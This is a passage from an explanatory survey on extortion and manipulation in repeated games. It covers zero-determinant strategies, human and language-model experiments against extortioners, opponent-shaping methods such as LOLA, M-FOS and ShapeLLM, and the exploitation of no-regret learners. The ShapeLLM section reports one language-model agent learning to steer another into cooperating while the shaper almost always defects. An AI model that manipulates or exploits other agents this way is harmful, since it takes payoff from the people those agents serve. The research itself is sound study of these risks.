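Press and Dyson's own proof uses determinants. A determinant is a single number calculated from a square table of numbers, and it is zero whenever one column of the table is a multiple of another. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Together, the two players' probabilities determine how likely each of the four outcomes is to follow each of the others. Write these sixteen probabilities as a table *M*, with a row for each outcome of the last round and a column for each outcome of the next. In the long run, the share of rounds with each outcome settles down to a list *v* that *M* leaves unchanged, so *vM* = *v*.
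2. Subtract 1 from each entry on the diagonal of *M* and call the result *M*′. Then *vM*′ = 0. By Cramer's rule, a standard result in algebra, the four shares in *v* are proportional to determinants that use only the first three columns of *M*′.
3. Now take any four numbers *f*, one for each outcome, and put them in place of the last column of *M*′. The determinant of this new table is proportional to the long-run average of *f*.
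4. Adding one column to another doesn't change a determinant. The first column of *M*′ concerns both players cooperating next, and the second concerns only Row cooperating. Adding the first to the second therefore gives the change in Row's cooperation after each outcome, which is exactly the list of adjustments in Row's strategy. Column has no influence on these four numbers.
5. Let *f* be Row's surplus minus three times Column's. Row has chosen its adjustments to be a multiple of *f*, so two columns are proportional and the determinant is zero. The long-run average of *f* is therefore zero as well.

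Press and Dyson called these strategies zero-determinant. Besides extorting Column, Row can use them to fix Column's payoff at any level between 1 and 3. For example, if Row cooperates with probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 in the four cases, Column averages 2 whatever it does. Row can't fix its own payoff in this way.

Column can't escape extortion by remembering more rounds than Row does. Because Row reacts only to the last round, any strategy Column uses with a longer memory gives the same average payoffs as some strategy that remembers one round. Changing strategy from move to move doesn't help Column either.

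### What a factor of three does to the payoffs

Suppose Column always cooperates. Row then cooperates with probability 11/13 after cooperating and 7/26 after defecting, and ends up cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11. Column gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the others, an average of 21/11 (about 1.91). Row gets 3 in those seven rounds and 5 in the other four, an average of 41/11 (about 3.73). Row's surplus is 2.73 and Column's is 0.91.

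If Column always defects, Row soon defects too, and never cooperates again after a round of mutual defection. Both then average 1.

Two extortioners who meet also drive each other down to 1. Each enforces a surplus three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Tit for tat does no better against an extortioner, because it makes the two payoffs equal, and equal surpluses can be in a ratio of three to one only if both are zero.

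| Column's strategy | Row | Column | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The same extortion strategy | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Compared with mutual cooperation, Row gains 0.73 from successful extortion and Column loses 1.09. The joint payoff falls from 6 to 5.64 because the players receive a total of 5 instead of 6 each time Row defects while Column cooperates. Successful extortion therefore mostly transfers payoff from Column to Row, as in the one-shot games with commitment. The large losses occur when extortion fails.

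A higher factor gives Row more if Column still cooperates fully, but with diminishing returns.

| Extortion factor | Row | Column | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
| Limit | 4.33 | 1 | 5.33 |

At the limit Column gets only its security level of 1, so it has no reason left to cooperate.

### Opponents that adapt and opponents that refuse

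Extortion works on a Column that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff without considering what Row is doing or why. Press and Dyson simulated such an opponent against a Row with an extortion factor of 5. Column changed its four probabilities in small steps, each of which raised its payoff. In every run it reached the extortionate outcome, with 1.59 for itself and 3.94 for Row, though Press and Dyson didn't prove that adaptation always leads there.

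A Column that understands the situation can instead refuse to cooperate. At a factor of 3, this lowers its own payoff by up to 0.91 per round but lowers Row's by three times as much. If Row notices and can change its strategy, it may settle for a lower factor, perhaps even 1. Press and Dyson compare this with rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game. But if Row has fixed its strategy, Column loses payoff by refusing and gets nothing in return.

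Row therefore benefits from being unable to respond, much as a player benefits from a binding commitment in a single round. Something must also stop Row from defecting more often. Once Column always cooperates, Row could get 5 in every round by always defecting, so this pair of strategies isn't a Nash equilibrium. For the deal to be stable without a commitment, Column would have to track how often Row defects and stop cooperating if Row defected more than usual, which is a form of trigger strategy.

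### Why extortion fails in a population

Extortion does badly when successful strategies spread through a population, because the more extortioners there are, the more often they meet each other. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) show that extortion is not evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers with a different strategy can displace it. In a population of only extortioners with a factor of 3, everyone gets 1, while a newcomer that always cooperates gets 1.91.

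With these payoffs, cooperators would spread until extortioners made up four ninths of the population, at which point both types would average about 2.5. But a player that always defects would average 3.2 in that mixture, so defectors would then spread.

Strategies that fix the opponent's payoff have a similar weakness. Adami and Hintze matched one that holds its opponent to 2 against "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The payoff-fixing strategy wins each match by about 2.45 to 2, but it gets only 2 against itself, whereas win-stay, lose-shift gets 3 against itself. In their model, win-stay, lose-shift drove the payoff-fixing strategy to extinction from every starting mixture they tried.

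Extortioners can still help cooperation get started. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, they were never the most common type, but they could break up a population of players that always defect. An extortioner in such a population gets the same payoff of 1 as everyone else, so extortioners can become common by chance. Once defectors are rare, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy takes over if the population is large enough. Extortion lasted only in very small populations, where a player can get ahead by outscoring its few rivals, even if its own score is low.

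Extortion also succeeds when the two sides come from separate populations, so that extortioners never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the microbes that live inside them. When the microbes evolved much faster than the hosts, the hosts came to extort the microbes and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Slow adaptation acted as a commitment for the hosts. When both sides evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other.

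### Generous strategies

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a version that measures from mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. A generous player takes the larger share of any loss. With a factor of 3, Row enforces

3 − *r* = 3(3 − *c*).

In one strategy that does this, Row always cooperates after Column cooperates. After Column defects, Row cooperates with probability 2/11 if Row itself cooperated and 4/11 if it defected. When Column always cooperates, both get 3. When Column always defects, Column gets 2.23 and Row only 0.69. Column still does best by cooperating, but Row can end up below its security level of 1, which never happens to an extortioner in the long run.

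The table below compares the two types when both use a factor of 3. Each cell shows the average payoff of the player named on the left.

| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Generous player** | 1.5 | 3 |

The extortioner beats the generous player 2.5 to 1.5. But whichever type it faces, a generous player scores more than an extortioner would, so generosity spreads in a population of only these two types.

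Stewart and Plotkin prove a broader result for a common version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give up some payoff to benefit the other. When payoff differences only weakly affect which strategies spread, generous strategies can replace every zero-determinant strategy that doesn't sustain full cooperation with its own kind. But in a population of 100, a generous strategy resists every possible newcomer only if its own loss is at most about twice its opponent's, so the factor of 3 used above is too high. In simulations that allowed any strategy with a one-round memory, populations spent over 100 times longer near these robust generous strategies than chance would predict.

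### Games that end

The results so far assume that the game never ends. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) work out which relations a player can enforce if the game continues after each round with some fixed probability. A player can enforce fewer relations when the game is likely to end soon, and they show how to find the lowest continuation probability at which each relation can be enforced.

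For the payoffs used here, extortion with a factor of 3 needs a continuation probability of at least 9/13, or about 69%. At that minimum, a game lasts just over three rounds on average. A factor of 1.5 needs a probability of at least 6/7, or an average of at least seven rounds. Milder extortion needs a longer game because Row has to defect in the first round, and if Column cooperates in that round, Row needs time to reduce its lead to the ratio it wants. Row cannot enforce exactly equal payoffs in a game that may end, although tit for tat does so in an endless game. These ratios hold for expected payoffs, so the ratio in any single game can differ by chance.

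Dimou and McAvoy also prove that a longer memory does not let Row enforce any additional relations between the payoffs. If any strategy can enforce a relation, so can one that uses only Column's last move and the probability with which Row cooperated in the last round.

### People against extortioners

The theory predicts that people who want to earn as much as possible will give in to an extortioner whose strategy is fixed. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested this with 60 students, who each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know how long the game would last or whether their opponent was a person. The program's strategy was either extortionate or generous, with a factor of 3 or 1.5.

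The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against, but less than the generous programs did. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortioners and 67.7% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing a generous program.

A person who cooperated 10% less often against the strong extortioner lost about 1.1 cents per round and reduced the program's earnings by about 2.9 cents, in a game where mutual cooperation paid each side 30 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret such refusals to cooperate as costly punishment, since people gave up money to hurt an unfair partner. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had influenced their decisions.

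Another possible explanation is that 60 rounds weren't enough for people to learn that cooperating earned them more. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) ran the two programs with a factor of 3 against 64 students for 500 rounds, and told the students they were playing a computer. This time extortion earned more than generosity. The table shows both experiments on the scale used above. People's payoffs in the first experiment are calculated from their average earnings minus the attendance fee.

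| Experiment and program | Program | Person | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbe and colleagues, extortion | 1.92 | 1.28 | 3.20 |
| Hilbe and colleagues, generosity | 2.37 | 2.80 | 5.17 |
| Xu and colleagues, extortion | 2.94 | 1.70 | 4.65 |
| Xu and colleagues, generosity | 2.26 | 2.75 | 5.01 |

In the longer experiment, people cooperated with the extortioner in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. Xu and colleagues changed both the length of the game and what people knew about their opponent, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. But even in the first 100 rounds, people cooperated much more often than they had over the whole of the earlier experiment. This suggests that knowing they faced a machine increased cooperation, perhaps because people can't shame a program into being fair. The joint payoff was lower under extortion in both experiments.

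People also try extortion. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports an experiment in which they succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse. Power over the other players helps people extort. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) describes games in which one member of each group could have another member replaced. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 became extortioners. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per round and the people they played with earned 16.1, while those who didn't extort earned 22.1.

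Rewards for beating an opponent can also sustain extortion that would otherwise be unprofitable. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) tested this with a €10 bonus for winning. Before the bonus, extortionate players earned more than their partners but less than generous players earned in a separate treatment with no bonus. The bonus more than made up the difference, and the extortioners didn't become more cooperative when their partners fought back.

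### Language models against extortioners

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) put five language models with freely available weights in the same position as the students. Each model played 30 rounds against each of the four programs from the 2014 experiment, and the researchers repeated every setting 50 times. Three were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and two were ordinary models trained to follow instructions.

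The table gives two measures in percentage points. The first is how much more often a model cooperated with generous programs than with extortionate ones. The second, retaliation, is how much less often the model cooperated after the program exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 33 | 47 |
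| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12 | −28 |

The students in the 2014 experiment had a gap of about 34 points on the first measure, so the DeepSeek model came closest to them. Llama cooperated more with extortioners than with generous programs, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call this behaviour passive compliance and warn that it leaves a model open to exploitation.

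Whether compliance is a mistake depends on the opponent. Retaliation would make sense against an extortioner that might back down, but the extortioners in this experiment never changed their strategies, so refusing to cooperate could not win better terms. The reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection against them, with a payoff of about 1, when steady cooperation with the stronger extortioner would have earned close to 1.9.

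The reasoning models don't seem to have been bargaining or punishing unfairness either. In the examples Jung and colleagues print, Qwen calculates the expected payoff of a single round. In round 14 of one game, it estimates that its opponent cooperates half the time, calculates an expected payoff of 3 for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating, and defects. This calculation ignores that the extortioner rewards cooperation by being more likely to cooperate in the next round.

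Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move in a single round may not lead to the highest total score. With the reminder, Qwen's gap between generous and extortionate programs grew from 53 to 80 points. Qwen cooperated more steadily with generous programs, but its cooperation with extortionate ones still collapsed quickly. The reminder had little effect on Llama.

The prompt also told the models exactly how many rounds they would play, which the students didn't know. A player who knows which round is last has a reason to defect in it, and a player who expects this may defect earlier, so some of the defection may be unrelated to extortion. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the study didn't test whether the much larger models that companies use as agents would give in, refuse or try to negotiate.

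## Steering an opponent that is still learning

Press and Dyson's extortioner never changes its strategy, while its partner learns to cooperate. An agent that understands how its partner learns can do more by changing its own behaviour during play to influence what the partner learns next, which researchers call opponent shaping. This is manipulation by the definition in the first section, because it changes the partner's learning but not its real options.

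A learning agent's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the simplest method, the agent plays some games and then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised its own payoff. A naive learner does this as if the other agent's behaviour were fixed. Two naive learners usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because neither accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns.

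### Looking one update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a learning rule called LOLA that does consider this. Agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will make one naive update, and adjusts its own parameters to raise the payoff it will get after that update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁*V*₁ + δη(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

- θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' parameters. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma each agent has five, which set its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round.
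- *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the agents' expected total payoffs, which depend on both sets of parameters.
- ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients. ∇₁*V*₁ lists how fast agent 1's payoff rises with each of its own parameters, and ∇₂*V*₁ lists how fast it rises with each of agent 2's.
- δ is the size of agent 1's step, and η is the size of the step it expects agent 2 to take.
- ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ is a table of how each of agent 1's parameters affects agent 2's gradient, and so the direction of agent 2's next update. Multiplying it by ∇₂*V*₁ (the ᵀ only turns that list on its side) weights each change in agent 2 by its value to agent 1.

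Without the final shaping term, this is the naive update. Suppose each agent has a single parameter, and raising it makes the agent more cooperative. Each unit increase in agent 1's parameter lowers agent 1's payoff by 0.3, while each unit increase in agent 2's parameter raises agent 1's payoff by 2. Each unit increase in agent 1's parameter also adds 0.5 to agent 2's gradient. If η is 1, the shaping term is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which outweighs the −0.3, so a LOLA agent 1 becomes more cooperative where a naive one would become less so.

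Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with negative payoffs. Adding 3 to each gives 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim. Two naive learners got 1.01 each on this scale, while two LOLA agents got 1.96 each, mostly by learning tit for tat. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, it got 1.72 and the naive learner got 1.46, so shaping helped both agents but helped the shaper more.

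LOLA looks only one update ahead, and it needs to know or estimate the other agent's parameters. It also assumes that the other agent is naive, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they expect to shape others without having to adapt themselves. In Chicken, this can lead both agents to crash. When a crash gave each player −100, two LOLA agents averaged about −86 each.

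### The opponent's whole course of learning as one game

That Chicken result comes from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), which proposed a method called M-FOS to avoid these problems. M-FOS treats the opponent's course of learning as one long game. Each step of the long game is a complete repeated game, after which the opponent updates its parameters and the shaper picks its next strategy. The shaper's payoff in the long game is the sum of its payoffs over all the steps (100 in the prisoner's dilemma). Ordinary trial-and-error training can then find a good way to play the long game. The method is model-free, meaning the shaper doesn't need a formula for how the opponent learns.

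The table shows results from both papers, on the same scale as before.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| LOLA | Naive | 1.72 | 1.46 | 3.18 |
| M-FOS | Naive | 2.49 | 0.86 | 3.35 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | 2.27 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | 1.99 | 1.99 | 3.98 |

The naive learner got less than its security level of 1 against M-FOS. M-FOS played tit for tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then switched repeatedly between an extortionate strategy and plain defection. The learner moved only a little towards its best reply at each update, so it never caught up with these switches. When Lu and colleagues replaced the learner with an opponent that computed its best reply to each new strategy, M-FOS settled on something close to zero-determinant extortion and got 2.29.

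The joint payoff was still higher than with two naive learners, because mutual defection is such a low baseline. Two M-FOS agents did best. For this result, Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents.

### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters. In each round, each agent read a description of the game and the last pair of moves, then answered with a single token, such as "C" or "D".

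The naive learner updated its parameters after every game of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after every five games, to maximise its total payoff across all five. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of each outcome, which carried over from game to game. The shaper could therefore observe how the opponent's behaviour changed after each update, although it never saw the opponent's parameters.

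After training, each pair played 100 more games. The researchers ran the shaping experiments with five random seeds and some of the baselines with ten. In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4, and the other payoffs are the usual 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In Chicken, each player gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3.

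| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent | Joint payoff, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 2.00 → 4.06 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 → 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 4.00 → 3.99 |

In Chicken, the baseline of 2 each averages runs in which one player or the other always gave way. With shaping, the opponent was always the one that gave way. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent ended up cooperating almost all the time with a shaper that almost always defected. The shaper had cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. Perhaps the opponent didn't recover because a learner that rarely defects gets little evidence of what defecting would earn.

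The results were similar when the opponent started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper got between 3.95 and 3.99, and the opponents that started out most cooperative ended up with the least. Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave a naive learner a count of the outcomes so far in the current game, to check whether this extra information alone explained the shaper's success. The naive learner still got only 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma. This control doesn't separate the effect of the shaper's memory of earlier games from that of its longer planning horizon, since the naive learner had neither.

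Shaping helped both agents in two other games. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A player who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. Two naive learners settled on hare in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 each, whereas a shaper and its opponent averaged 3.96 each. The other game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper got 6 instead of the usual 3 for mutual cooperation. The opponent's payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86 and the shaper's from 1.00 to 5.88. About half of the shaper's payoff came from the bonus, but the rest still exceeded 1.00. With ordinary payoffs, however, the same method led the shaper to exploit its opponent.

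Garcia Segura and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small model, in games with two moves and no conversation. Larger models might be harder to shape or better at shaping others, and agents that can talk could negotiate or announce their intentions. The set-up also gave the shaper unusual power, because the opponent retrained after every 20 rounds, only on its games with the shaper. A company's agent might keep the same parameters for months, or learn from thousands of partners at once, and the experiment doesn't show how much influence one partner would then have.

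Retraining may not be necessary, though, because an agent can also adapt within a single interaction by using what has happened so far, as language models do when they pick up a pattern from their prompt. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against random opponents. The networks learned to identify their opponent and respond well within the same game. When the researchers froze one of these networks and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it.

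When two such extortioners trained against each other, both became more cooperative as each adapted to the other's pressure to cooperate. Agents also learned to cooperate if they played half their games against each other and half against random opponents, but they ended up defecting if the researchers removed the random opponents or told the agents whom they were facing. Being open to extortion therefore helped make cooperation possible. These networks were built for this one game, so it is unknown whether deployed language models would behave the same way.

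### Regret and swap regret

The experiments show what particular learners did. A separate line of theory asks how much a strategic player, the optimiser, can gain from any learner that meets a certain standard. The most common standard is based on regret, the difference between what the learner got and what it would have got from the best single move, used in every round against the same moves by the optimiser:

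regret = max over *b* of Σₜ [*u*(*a*ₜ, *b*) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)]

Here *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ are the optimiser's and learner's moves in round *t*, and *u* is the learner's payoff. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the optimiser does. Swap regret compares the learner's play with the best rule π for replacing each of its moves with another:

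swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [*u*(*a*ₜ, π(*b*ₜ)) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)]

A commuter who sometimes drives and sometimes takes the train has regret if driving every day would have been quicker. The commuter has swap regret if driving would have been quicker on the days they took the train. Low swap regret is the stricter standard because it covers every rule for replacing one move with another, including the rule of always making the same move.

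The benchmark for the optimiser is its Stackelberg value, the payoff it gets by committing first to its best mixed strategy when the other player then best-responds. In the first game of the section on commitment, Column's Stackelberg value is 2.5, which it gets by committing to play left with probability 3/4. Column got 3 in that game with a conditional commitment, which this benchmark doesn't allow.

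*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an optimiser can secure almost its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's moves is redundant. The optimiser plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best, and the learner soon settles on that reply. The optimiser doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses.

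### Getting more than the Stackelberg value

An optimiser can gain much more against some no-regret learners. Many popular algorithms are mean-based, meaning that they nearly always choose the move that would have earned the most so far. Deng and colleagues use the following game to show how to exploit them. The optimiser picks the row, and its payoff is listed first. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

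| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play bottom while the learner plays right, but the learner's best reply to bottom is middle. To make right a best reply, the optimiser must commit to top at least half the time, which gives it an average payoff of 0 or less. Its Stackelberg value is 0.

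Now suppose they play 2,000 rounds, and the optimiser plays top for the first 1,000 and bottom for the rest:

1. During the first 1,000 rounds, left looks best to the learner. By the end, left would have earned 100 in total, middle −1,000 and right 0. The optimiser has earned nothing so far.
2. The optimiser switches to bottom. Left now loses 1 per round, so its total takes 100 rounds to fall to 0.
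3. The learner switches to right, whose total is still 0. The total for middle is −900 and rises by 1 per round, so it doesn't catch up until the last round. The optimiser gets 2 in each of the remaining 900 rounds.

The optimiser earns 1,800, or 0.9 per round. The learner earns 0. The best single move in hindsight would also have earned 0, so the learner has no regret. But it would have earned 900 more by playing middle whenever it played right, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round.

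*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why a learner with no swap regret avoids this trap. The learner keeps a separate tally for each move, covering only the rounds in which it played that move. When it switches to right, it starts a new tally that leaves out the old losses, so middle is soon ahead. The learner then moves to middle, and the optimiser gets −2.

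Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser cannot average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. If the rounds are grouped by the learner's move, the move in each group must be close to a best reply to the optimiser's average behaviour in those rounds, because otherwise the learner would have swap regret. The optimiser therefore averages at most about its Stackelberg value in every group, and so overall. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner if the game is constant-sum or the learner has only two moves.

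### What the cap means for the language models

Both exceptions are relevant to the ShapeLLM experiments, in which every learner had two moves. The shaper's Stackelberg value is 3 in Chicken and 4 in the stag hunt, so it could have got about the same payoffs as it did, 2.98 and 3.96, by committing to go straight or to hunt stag. Its Stackelberg value is only 1 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and 0 in matching pennies, but it got 3.96 and 0.99. It couldn't have kept getting that much against a no-regret learner in the long run. The language model that got 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma could have got at least 1 by always defecting, so its regret was at least 0.9 per round by the end.

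In this game, the no-regret standard that keeps a learner from being led into exploitation also keeps it from being led into cooperation, because regret takes the other player's moves as given. Defecting always earns more against a fixed sequence of moves, so a no-regret learner ends up defecting even against a tit-for-tat partner that would reward cooperation. It would also have defected against the shaper that received a bonus for mutual cooperation, and would have earned about 1 instead of 2.86.

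### Limits and costs of protection

The optimiser may be able to exceed the cap on its payoff for a long time. Hartline gives an example in which a learner chooses between two moves that differ by at most a small amount ε in its own payoff, while the optimiser gets 1 if the learner picks the slightly worse one. The optimiser's Stackelberg value is 0, but if ε is 0.01 and the learner's average regret is still 0.005, the optimiser can get 0.5 per round. The learner loses so little from the worse move that it is slow to stop choosing it.

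The cap also does not protect the learner from a player that commits first. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) confirms that an optimiser facing a learner with no swap regret does best in the long run by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round. In Chicken, the optimiser always goes straight, so the learner always swerves and gets a payoff of 1.

This gives each user a reason to abandon such a learner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that two players who both use no-swap-regret learning will both want to keep using it only if each already gets close to its Stackelberg value. In the Chicken game above, that value is 3 for each player, but their payoffs never add up to more than 4. At least one of them could so gain by becoming the optimiser, and if both do, they may crash.

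A learner with private information needs stronger protection against manipulation. Hartline describes an earlier result about a seller and a buyer who bids using a mean-based learner. By manipulating what the learner infers, the seller can extract nearly everything the buyer would have gained from trade. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) extends the theory to games in which the learner has private information, and shows that avoiding ordinary swap regret is no longer enough. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, profile swap regret, that rules out manipulation in these games. Any learner that fails to keep profile swap regret low would earn strictly more against some optimiser by using a rule that keeps it low.

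Learners are also harder to protect when there are several of them. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) calls a group of learners manipulable if an optimiser can gain by varying its strategy over time instead of repeating one mixed strategy. In its example, two learners each try to match the optimiser's choice of 0 or 1, while the optimiser wants the learners to differ from each other. If the optimiser randomises, chance streaks push both learners towards the same number, so they agree more often. If it alternates strictly between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to 50–50 and differ about half the time. This is better for the optimiser, even though neither learner has swap regret. The proof guarantees only a tiny gain, but the gain doesn't disappear in longer games.

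Collina and colleagues construct learning rules that prevent this if all the learners adopt them. The learners don't have to share secret random numbers, but they must compute a Nash equilibrium of a game among themselves in every round, which can be extremely slow. The researchers prove that this slowness is unavoidable in general, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. If one learner departs from the rules in a harmful way, the others can detect it and fall back on ordinary no-swap-regret learning, but they then lose their joint protection.

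### Misreporting goals to one's own agent

A user can also steer other people's agents without playing any moves. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each enter their goals into a no-regret learner, which then plays on their behalf. Entering false goals can benefit a user, even though the agent then pursues those false goals, because the other agents learn from its behaviour and may change theirs in response.

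In one example, two firms use learning agents to choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs ½ to make. If both firms report their costs honestly, each agent learns to produce 1/6. If firm 1 tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, that agent learns to produce 1/4 and firm 2's agent cuts back to 1/8. The table gives the firms' true profits, multiplied by 1,000.

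| Reports | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 27.8 | 27.8 | 55.6 |
| Only firm 1 reports a lower cost | 31.3 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Both report 2/5, the equilibrium | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

The users are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, since each gains by misreporting alone but both lose when both misreport. But their customers benefit, because the price falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

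In other games, misreporting can help both users. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example in which Row's payoffs for left and right are 1 and 3 in the top row and 2 and 4 in the bottom row. Bottom is always better for Row, but Column responds to bottom with left and to top with right. With honest reports, the agents learn to play bottom and left, and Row gets 2. If Row could commit to top, it would get 3, because Column would then play right.

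A false report can serve as that commitment. If Row's user enters a payoff of 5 instead of 1 for top and left, then on average Row's agent plays top half the time, Column's agent plays left only a quarter of the time, and Row gets 3. When both users misreport as well as they can, play approaches top and right, which is better for both than the honest outcome. In a third group of games, similar to matching pennies, each user can gain by misreporting if the other reports honestly, but in equilibrium both get exactly what they would have got by reporting honestly.

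These results apply to every kind of no-regret learner, including those with no swap regret, because the user changes the agent's goal and not how well it learns. The usual advice about bidding can also fail when people use learning agents. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, people who bid for themselves do best to bid what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan report that users of learning agents can gain by misreporting that value to their agents. In a first-price auction, where people normally bid less than the item is worth to them, users prefer to tell their agents the truth.

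## Persuasion and deception as games of information

An agent can change another agent's choice by controlling what that agent knows, without shaping how it learns. Kamenica (2019) lists this as one of three ways to influence behaviour. The other two are offering incentives, which include threats, and making an action easier to carry out.

Suppose a seller's agent offers a product to a buyer's agent at a fixed price. The product is good with probability 0.3, and only the seller knows whether it is. A sale gives the seller 1 either way. The buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 on a bad one, and both get 0 if there is no sale. A buyer that knows only this probability expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from buying, so it refuses.

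### Claims that cost nothing

The seller could say that the product is good. Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and the receiver can't check it. If the buyer bought whenever it heard "good", the seller would say "good" about every product, and the word would carry no information. The buyer therefore ignores it, and nothing is sold. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) states that this is the only equilibrium outcome of a game with the same structure, in which a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge to convict. If the buyer could see the quality, each side would get 0.3 on average. Nobody is deceived, but because the seller could lie, the two together get 0.6 less on average than they would if the buyer could see the quality.

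Cheap talk can convey more information when the sender and receiver want similar things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, complete honesty is an equilibrium if the two have the same payoffs. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the notes show that talking gives them the same payoffs as meaningless chatter. For cases in between, Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

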